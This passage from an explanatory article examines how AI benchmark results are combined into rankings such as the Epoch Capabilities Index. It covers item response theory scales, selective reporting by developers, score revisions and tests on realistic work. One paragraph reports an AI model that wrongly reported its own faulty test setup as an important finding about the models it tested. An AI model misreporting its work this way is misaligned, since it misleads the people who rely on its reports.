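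A comparison of two real rankings gives a similar result. Lin and Lin used 14 of Artificial Analysis' evaluations to rank 603 model configurations and compared the result with the company's own index in September 2026. Spearman's correlation was 0.970 and Kendall's was 0.862, so about 7% of pairs were in the opposite order. Both rankings are based largely on the company's own measurements, so they would share any errors in them. The list also runs from very weak to very strong models, which raises the correlation, as it did for MixEval. However, the two rankings also include different evaluations and convert the scores differently, so the weights may account for only part of the disagreement.

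Both rankings put the same two configurations of Claude Fable 5.1 first and second, and 17 of Lin and Lin's top 20 were also in the company's top 20. But the positions of some models near the top differed enough to matter to a buyer or developer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high setting, was 10th in one ranking and 22nd in the other, and Claude Fable 5 was 17th in one and 6th in the other.

Models change places easily because their scores are so close together. In Lin and Lin's ranking of the Artificial Analysis data, the typical gap between neighbouring models was only 0.004 standard deviations. When they added four copies of one evaluation at a time, the most affected model moved 16 places on average under the crowding rule and 99 under equal weights.

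## Comparing models that took different tests

Most models have no score on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' score table was about a fifth full, and Lin and Lin's was about a tenth full. Filling the gaps once would help only for a while. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Testers then move on to harder benchmarks, which many older models never take.

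A plain average of whatever scores exist rewards models for taking easy tests. In this invented table, A took only an easy benchmark, B took only a hard one, and C took both:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Mean of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | | 88 |
| B | | 38 | 38 |
| C | 80 | 17 | 48.5 |

Ranking the models by mean score gives the order A, C, B, although B scored more than twice as high as C on the only test they both took. C's developer could also raise C's mean from 48.5 to 80 by not publishing its result on the hard test.

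### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Schools and examination boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Item response theory, which Fluid Benchmarking uses to choose questions, addresses it by placing the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one numerical line. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, only the difference between the two matters:

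chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if two units higher, and 12% if two units lower.

When every model answers the same questions, the Rasch model gives the same ranking as the average score. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two, and identical rankings, on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The Rasch model becomes useful for ranking when models have answered different questions.

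Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. If they range from trivial to very hard, the score rises slowly as ability increases.

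Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

where s is the score as a fraction. Suppose both benchmarks in the invented table have a slope of 2, the easy one has a difficulty of 1.0 and the hard one has a difficulty of 2.5. The abilities are then:

- A: 1.0 + ln(0.88/0.12)/2 = 2.00
- B: 2.5 + ln(0.38/0.62)/2 = 2.26
- C: 1.69 from the easy benchmark and 1.71 from the hard one

The order is now B, A, C. The formula also predicts the missing scores. A should get about 27% on the hard benchmark, and B should get about 92% on the easy one.

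### Fitting the scale

In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a program has to estimate them together with the abilities. Ho and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the formula to predict every score in the table, and add up the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. Empty cells don't count.
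3. Adjust the abilities, difficulties and slopes to make this sum as small as possible. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates where there is little data.

The fit takes a few seconds on an ordinary score table. The paper's fit estimated 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each unknown.

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes nothing. Two values therefore have to be fixed by convention, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public Epoch Capabilities Index instead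 sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a model's index value is

130 + 20 × (C − C(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))/(C(GPT-5) − C(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))

The method also needs some models to have taken more than one benchmark. In the invented table, only C took both. With slopes of 2, C's 80% on the easy benchmark puts it 0.69 above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 17% on the hard one puts it 0.79 below that one's, so the difficulties must be about 1.5 apart. Without C, the hard benchmark and B could move up or down the scale together without changing any predicted score, so it would be impossible to tell from the data whether A or B was better.

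One shared model is enough only if the slope is already known. Estimating both the slope and the difficulty of a new benchmark requires at least two models of different ability that have also taken other tests, and in practice more, because every score contains noise. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and they report that varying this cutoff made little difference to their results.

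Benchmarks differ in influence under this method, even though nobody chooses their weights. When a model's estimated ability rises, its predicted score on a benchmark rises by about α × p × (1 − p) per unit of ability, where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the predicted score. In a least-squares fit, the benchmark's influence on the ability estimate is proportional to the square of that rate. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one with a predicted score of 50% therefore has about 28 times the influence of one with a predicted score of 95%. As a result, benchmarks that strong models have nearly saturated have little influence on how those models compare, but they still help rank weak ones.

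However, the method can still give too much weight to benchmarks that are near-duplicates. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because the program treats each benchmark's total score as one observation. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but many publishers release only total scores.

### Checks against other evidence

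The benchmarks in the paper range from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test from 2016, to agent tasks from 2025. Epoch AI ran five of them itself, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and FrontierMath, and collected scores for the rest from outside sources.

Ho and colleagues checked the estimated abilities against measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's task time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. The R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.85.

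Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond reached an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it had only about ten models in common with METR's data, and a high R² is easier to get with so few. The other 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, which is one reason to use a common scale.

The comparison with METR supports the index, though the wide range of models raises the correlation, as it did for MixEval. The result is therefore better evidence that the index tracks progress over time than that it can correctly order two models released in the same month.

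The formula also reproduced the scores in the table fairly well. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The program had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the R² values don't measure how well it would predict new ones. Some of the remaining error comes from models with uneven abilities, because the formula gives each model only one ability value.

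The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these. Few models do well on such tests, so most scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve, where small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. With a slope of 2, the difference between scores of 2% and 4% corresponds to 0.36 units of ability, while that between 50% and 52% corresponds to 0.04. A few wrongly graded answers on a very hard benchmark can therefore change its estimated difficulty considerably.

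### Comparing models across years

A common scale can compare models that no single benchmark could separate. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Some of the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated were:

| Model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
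| o1 (high) | 2.28 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 |

They found that the ability of the best available model had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten strongest models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another, or less than five months of progress.

Comparisons across many years depend on chains of benchmarks linked by shared models, and each link adds error. If the estimated gap in difficulty between two neighbouring benchmarks has a standard error of 0.1 units, and the errors are independent, a chain of four such gaps has a standard error of 0.2. Some links also rest on few shared models, since few testers spend money running a new model on a test it will almost certainly ace.

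A ranking needs only the order of the models' abilities, but measuring the speed of progress also requires the distances between them, which depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating ability to score. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and another improves from 85% to 95% on the same benchmark. On the logistic curve, the first gain is 0.20 units and the second is 0.60. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the two gains would be equal. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale's roughly straight relationship with METR's measurements gives that description some support, but treating the distances as exact would be risky.

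Ho and colleagues also used the scale to look for changes in the rate of progress. They fitted two straight lines to the leading models' abilities and used a program to locate the break between them. The break fell in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. On artificial data, the same procedure usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend using the procedure to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

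### The index in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this framework to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, compared with 38 in the paper. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Each must also give scores between 0 and 1, which excludes tests that rate models through head-to-head contests.

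The main change of method in 2026 came on November 4, when *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced the search for a single best set of values with a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different values are. The original paper's error bars showed how far an ability could move before the fit became 5% worse, a range that can't be interpreted directly as a probability. The new method can estimate the chance that one AI model is more capable than another.

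The update barely changed the scores themselves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an average shift of about one point for models stronger than GPT-4. They also give these results:

- Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169.
- GPT-6 Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.
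- GPT-6 Astra had only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves more than one chance in four that Opus 5.5 is the better model.

By the middle of November, the two models at the top of the index were Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra would be substantial if that relationship still held, but it is based on much weaker models and may not extend to a score of 174.

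The probabilities also depend on the details of the new statistical model. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises how that model treats perfect scores. The logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so no finite ability corresponds to a perfect score, and an analyst may have to replace 100% with a slightly lower number. The choice can matter a great deal. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a score of 99% implies an ability 2.3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% implies 3.5 units. In a full fit, an AI model's results on harder tests should limit the effect, but the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

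### Use in a developer's safety assessment

Anthropic has used a version of the index to judge whether AI is speeding up AI development. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in April, includes results from what the company calls its internal fork of the index. The fork combines internal and external benchmarks, so its values aren't interchangeable with those on Epoch AI's leaderboard.

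Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold for automated research and development. *Overview*, an online summary of the card, reports that capabilities rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after a break in the trend as before it, depending on where the analysts placed the break. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for earlier models, and attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers.

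The index can't confirm that explanation because the trend in model capabilities would look the same whether people or AI systems had made the advances. The wide range of ratios also makes the trend poor evidence for any particular rate of acceleration. This is consistent with the false alarms that Ho and colleagues found in their artificial data.

### Different settings under one benchmark name

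The formula assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. But two scores on the same benchmark may come from different prompts, tools or time limits. Ho and colleagues note that their outside sources generally didn't use the same scaffold for every model. When a model had several results under different settings, they kept the highest, which favours models tested under more settings.

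Software updates can have a similar effect. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), many models' scores on that coding benchmark jumped after Epoch AI upgraded its testing setup. If a score table mixed results from the old and new setups, the models tested earlier would look worse than they are.

The size of the resulting error depends on how many other scores a model has. Suppose a better scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 2. If this is the model's only result, its estimated ability rises by 0.2 units, or more than four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. If the model has four other equally informative results, the error falls to about 0.04 units, or less than a month of progress. The error doesn't shrink this way if the same developer's scaffold improves all five results.

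Epoch AI addresses this mainly by running some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. Evaluators can also treat a model at different effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it answers, as separate models. For example, Epoch AI's data includes the setting in the name "GPT-5 mini (medium)".

Analysts can also treat two versions of a test as two benchmarks. If a new setup makes the test easier for every model by the same amount, the program can give the new version a lower difficulty, and the abilities stay comparable. But splitting the test leaves fewer shared results to link the models, and it can't help when a setup suits some models better than others. Another option is to leave out benchmarks with conflicting settings, as Lin and Lin did.

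### Scores that developers leave out

A common scale corrects for the difficulty of the tests a model took, but it assumes that results are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model did. That assumption may fail because developers have an obvious reason not to publish poor results.

Suppose a model's scores on different benchmarks imply abilities that are normally distributed around its true general level, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. If the developer runs five tests and publishes all but the worst, the average of the published results is too high by about 0.06 units. If it runs ten and publishes the best four, the average is too high by 0.18 units, or about four months of progress. The program cannot detect this, because the four published scores can be accurate and fit the curve well.

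Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose their most flattering results, but says it also uses its own tests and independently run leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad. Including these scores reduces the bias in proportion to their influence. In the last example, if four independent results had as much influence as the four chosen results, the error would fall from 0.18 to 0.09 units.

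The minimum of four benchmarks doesn't protect against selection, since a developer can choose four results as easily as one. Epoch AI applies a stricter rule to its indices for single fields, such as maths. A model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field to be included. This prevents a ranking from resting only on results at the flat ends of the curve, but it doesn't prevent selection either, because the rule applies only to the scores that are available.

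Developers can also raise their models' scores by training them for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far those models are behind the leading closed ones. Independent testing doesn't correct this, because training for a test raises a model's score no matter who runs the test.

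### Published scores that change later

Because the program estimates all abilities and difficulties together, a new result for one model can change the scores of others. In the invented example, B's ability of 2.26 depends on the hard benchmark having a difficulty of 2.5. If results from later, stronger models lower that estimate to 2.2, B's ability falls to 1.96 and A, with 2.00, moves ahead, even though neither model has answered any new questions. A model tested mainly on the newest benchmarks is especially exposed to such revisions, because the difficulty of those benchmarks is probably overestimated.

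Published scores have already changed enough to matter near the top of the ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By October 23, Fable 5.1 was at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so its score changed before the switch to the Bayesian model. By November 11, Astra's score had reached 169. New benchmark results for the two models may explain part of these changes, but anyone who compared Astra's old score with Fable 5.1's new one would have seen a tie.

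Scores can also change when the estimates for the two reference models change. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, or 2.2 times the distance between the two references. If new data raised the estimated distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 by 5% and changed nothing else, that distance would still count as 20 points by definition, so Fable 5.2 would drop to about 172. The order of the models would stay the same. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data, and that it may revisit the reference points.

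Revisions are an acceptable drawback of a scale that can take in new benchmarks, and they often make old estimates more accurate. But scores can be safely compared only within the same version of the index. A company that tied a safety threshold to a fixed score, such as 180, would need to specify the version.

### Using only partial rankings

Himmi and colleagues offer an alternative that uses only partial rankings, meaning the order of the models that took each benchmark, so it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. In the invented table, the easy benchmark ranks A above C, and the hard one ranks B above C. The complete rankings A-B-C and B-A-C both fit these results, so C is last, and A and B are tied.

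The common scale breaks this tie by using the size of the gaps. B leads C by 0.55 units on the hard benchmark, and A leads C by 0.30 units on the easy one, so B ranks first. These gaps are useful evidence if the two slopes are accurate. But if the easy benchmark's slope were 1 instead of 2, A would lead C by 0.61 units and rank first, even though the partial rankings would be the same.

A method based on ranks is also unaffected by a change in settings that raises or lowers every model's score without altering the order, and it has no reference models whose revision could shift the other models' results. But ranks don't measure the distance between models, so they can't show how fast models are improving or how much better a new leader is than the last one. Using ranks also doesn't protect against selective reporting, because a developer who withholds a poor result removes the model's low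 rank along with its low score.

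## What the combined score measures and what it leaves out

Finally, combining benchmarks is useful only if the combined score measures something worth ranking models by. The main evidence that it does is that benchmarks largely agree, which suggests that they all reflect one underlying ability.

### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The description of the method gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake.) Epoch AI cites this agreement as the reason for building an index around a single capability.

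If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means two benchmarks rank about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. The figure is about 20% for benchmarks in the same category and 25% for benchmarks in different categories, so two benchmarks on different subjects disagree only slightly more often than two on the same subject.

The Epoch Capabilities Index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, and the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this agreement is automatic because these benchmarks are all inputs to the index.

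Principal component analysis summarises the agreement in a table of scores as a few numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

With two benchmarks, x and y, and a positive correlation r between them, the components are

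first = (x + y)/√2, with variance 1 + r

second = (x − y)/√2, with variance 1 − r

The first component is proportional to the average of the two benchmarks' scores, and the second to the difference between them. If r is 0.6, the first accounts for 1.6/2 = 80% of the variation and the second for 20%.

If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first principal component accounts for r + (1 − r)/k of the variation. For 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, that is 75%, and each of the other 16 components accounts for 1.6%. Real benchmarks, however, form clusters. Suppose a suite has eight maths and eight coding benchmarks, with correlations of 0.79 within each subject and 0.68 between them. The first component still accounts for 75% of the variation. The second, which is the maths average minus the coding average, accounts for 7%, about five times as much as any of the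 rest. A combined score can therefore capture most of the variation but miss a difference that matters to someone choosing a model to write code.

### Why benchmarks agree

A large first component doesn't explain why scores rise together. Models may have a general ability, such as careful reasoning, that helps with almost every task. But scores would also rise together if developers gave each new model more training data in every subject, even if learning maths did nothing for coding. A shared test format, such as multiple choice, also makes scores rise together.

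As with MixEval, a wide range of models also raises the correlation. Let r be the correlation between two benchmarks among models released at about the same time, and let B be the variance in ability between release periods, as a multiple of the variance within one period. If both benchmarks rise equally from period to period, their correlation across all the models is

(r + B)/(1 + B)

With r = 0.3 and B = 2, the result is 0.77. Two benchmarks can therefore agree well across the whole history of language models but only weakly on the current models a buyer is comparing.

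Epoch AI notes that its own correlations also depend on the range of models compared. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ. Sha and Zhao found an extreme case on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where a correlation could be positive or negative depending on which models they included.

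### More than one ability

In a 2025 article, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that the second component of benchmark scores set Anthropic's Claude models apart from the others. The Claude models were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at maths and at tasks involving images. A developer's priorities could produce such a pattern without making its models better or worse overall.

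The index's separate scores for maths and software engineering show a similar contrast. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A software company relying on the overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index measures four abilities instead of one and adds groups of people as test-takers. A single scale of ability and difficulty can't account for the results of both people and models. Most people get nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI right but do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

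In the extended version, each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its four abilities. These correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. But only about 6% of the score table was filled in, and repeated runs of the program initially produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the groups of people differently. Scores may reflect several abilities even when the table is too sparse to identify them.

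### How rankings change with the subject

Sorting the questions by subject shows more directly what a single score leaves out. *BenchHub*, the tool introduced in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), does this for 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks. A language model labels each question by subject, skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. On a validation set, the model chose the right subject 87% of the time.

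The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 of the English questions. Of the 105 model pairs, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the science category and the art and sports category. A typical model's best and worst ranks across the six subjects were five places apart.

Models with similar overall accuracy also had different strengths. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 percentage points, the median overall difference was 1.24 points, while the median of the average difference per subject was 4.70 points. Noise can't explain most of this, since it would add less than a point if the questions were spread evenly over the six subjects. Still, the differences per subject were modest, with the largest average for any such pair at 8.46 points. Most buyers would notice them only if their work were concentrated in one subject.

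The labels also show that tests with the same purpose can differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science questions make up 25.5% of the Chatbot Arena prompts but more than half of both MMLU and MixEval. About 65% of the English questions fall outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. The designer of a combined score may therefore not know what mix of subjects it averages over.

### Measuring how even a model is

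In *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi propose a number called Harmony to report beside a benchmark's average. It measures how evenly a model performs across the benchmark's subfields. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the questions into subfields. The researchers group questions on which the model makes similar predictions, though a fixed list of topics also works.
2. Find the model's accuracy in each subfield, a(i), and its overall accuracy, μ. Let w(i) be the subfield's share of the questions.
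3. Give each subfield a mass that falls as its accuracy moves away from the overall accuracy, then divide by the total so that the masses p(i) add up to 1:

   p(i) ∝ w(i) × exp(−((a(i) − μ)/b)²)

4. Calculate how evenly the mass is spread over the k subfields:

   Harmony = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)/ln k

The value b sets how quickly the mass falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subfield accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. Harmony runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means every subfield has equal mass.

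Here are four invented models with the same average on a benchmark of four equally large subfields:

| Accuracy in each subfield | Average | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 80, 75, 65, 60 | 70 | 0.97 |
| 90, 80, 60, 50 | 70 | 0.97 |
| 80, 80, 80, 40 | 70 | 0.79 |

Harmony identifies the last model, whose average hides one weak subfield. But because b grows with the spread, the second and third models get the same value, even though the third has gaps twice as wide. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to describe how performance is distributed, not how large the differences are. Readers need the subfield scores to see how large a weakness is.

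The researchers calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions that were very similar to others. Average accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the expected result because the researchers removed more questions from low-Harmony benchmarks. Harmony also describes one benchmark at a time. A publisher could apply it to a suite by treating each benchmark as a subfield, but would first need to put the scores on a common scale. Otherwise, a difficult benchmark would look like a weakness in every model.

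### Predicting results on other tasks

One way to decide how many numbers a suite should report is to check which ones best predict a model's results on tasks it hasn't attempted. Psychologists call this predictive validity. Lin and Lin applied the idea to rankings by hiding whole benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the scores themselves.

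They built a dataset called WILD, in which 65 models each answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The tasks come from 27 existing datasets and include maths, coding, business and multiple-choice knowledge. The researchers ran every model with the same software, so the table has no gaps and no mixture of testing setups. Their experiment worked like this:

1. Choose 55 models at random for training and set aside the other 10. Repeat this 20 times with different selections.
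2. Divide the tasks into one group that the 10 new models may take and another that they may not.
3. Fit a statistical model to the training models' answers on all the tasks.
4. Give each new model a small number of questions from the permitted tasks, then predict its accuracy on the others.

The statistical model is an extension of item response theory. The chance of a correct answer is

σ(α × (g + Σ K(j)θ(j) − δ))

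Here g is the AI model's general ability, and the θ(j) are three more specific abilities. Each question has a difficulty δ, a discrimination α and weights K(j) that determine how much it draws on each specific ability. Every question draws fully on general ability. As in Fluid Benchmarking, the program chooses each question based on the earlier answers, here to reduce the uncertainty in its predictions as much as possible.

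The average error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. The method with several abilities predicted better than the one with a single ability when the program could choose questions during the test. When it had to select all the questions in advance, the two methods did about equally well up to 32 questions. A short test seems to measure mainly general ability, and finer distinctions need more evidence.

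Krumdick and colleagues also found direct support for combining benchmarks, since predictions from a fixed number of questions generally improved as those questions came from more tasks. Using more questions still helps eventually. With 1,024 questions, a simpler method that fits a separate regression to each target task did better than their own method, at least when all the questions were chosen in advance.

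Questions also vary greatly in how many tokens they use. With GPT-4o, an average question from a reasoning task about faulty tables uses 60 times as many tokens as an MMLU question about world religions. When the program chose questions by expected information per expected token, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reduce the error to 7 points. Choosing only the questions expected to use the fewest tokens didn't work.

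Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because the researchers used 128 questions per task. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone shifts the measured score by about 3 points on average. Even so, an error of 6 or 7 points is large compared with the differences between leading models. A developer can use these predictions to estimate roughly how well a new model will do on a task, but not to determine whether it will beat a close rival.

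The 112 tasks were also new only to the 10 models being tested. The 55 training models had already answered them, which gave the program each question's difficulty and the abilities it required. A suite used to predict results on a completely new kind of task wouldn't have that information. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results also hold for them. Every target was itself a benchmark task, so accurate predictions don't rule out an error common to all benchmarks.

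### What nearly all benchmarks have in common

Most benchmarks use tasks with answers that are easy to check. They give the model clear instructions and everything it needs for the task, often in English. Any advantage a model gets from these conditions appears in every score, so adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't remove it.

Some of this bias comes from how publishers choose benchmarks. Epoch AI says it chose the first tests it ran itself because they were convenient to run, widely used and not yet saturated. This was reasonable because inconvenient tests cost more and produce fewer results, but a suite built this way will underrepresent work that is awkward to test. Epoch AI uses outside results partly to cover realistic tasks that would be too expensive for it to run.

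Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* indicates the size of the gap. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI models, compared 29 public agent benchmarks with an official list of American occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task covered by at least five benchmark questions. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and maths, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. By Mercor's count, the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. The company has an interest in finding gaps that new benchmarks could fill. Its map also leaves out saturated tests and ordinary question-and-answer tests, which cover some medical and educational knowledge, although knowing the answers to medical exam questions is only a small part of a nurse's work.

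Adding other languages doesn't automatically correct the emphasis on English. According to BenchHub's labels, 76.1% of the questions in the Korean counterpart of MMLU are about science and technology, while most questions in the English original are about the humanities and social sciences. A model that does better on the Korean test may simply be better at science.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye give another reason why benchmark scores can overstate practical usefulness. Designers often set a test's difficulty to separate new models from older ones, without comparing the models with people.

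### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested this gap by giving models work that its own staff do. The project began in early 2026, when one researcher tried to automate his own job and the models failed every task. *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly, judging the results subjectively and repeating the exercise as models improve.

The larger version, from October, tested six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. Models had to gather context and use tools, and graders checked each result against a list of requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

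Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that the requirements the models meet may be the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplied the correct limit would not have exposed this mistake.

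Hong published a second round on November 17, again with six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hand-graded scores averaged 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models had roughly equal scores at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index barely reflected the 17-point difference in how well they did Epoch AI's work.

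Fable 5.2's 17-point lead is large, but it is an average over a small number of tasks. If there are 11 tasks, as in October, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average lead is 20/√11 = 6 points. The lead would then be clear evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at this kind of work. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9 points and the lead falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Human graders can also differ in how strictly they apply the requirements.

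Epoch AI also changes the tasks. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking what models still can't do, but it also lowers the average score, so the scores understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can already do.

GDPx, another collection of professional tasks, produced a different leader in the same month. It comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they called Astra bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to have the most value and deliberately left out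 others, such as government and real estate.

The two results are compatible, since research and design work at one small organisation may well suit a different model than chip design or law does. But they show that a ranking still depends on which tasks are included, even when realistic work replaces exam questions. An employer who wants to know which model suits its staff will learn more from testing models on a dozen varied, carefully graded tasks of its own than from a small lead on either list.

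### Averaging safety with ability

Some people who use rankings also want to know whether a model is honest and refuses to help with dangerous projects. General rankings include little about this. By BenchHub's labels, fewer than 0.3% of MixEval's questions concern values or alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions).

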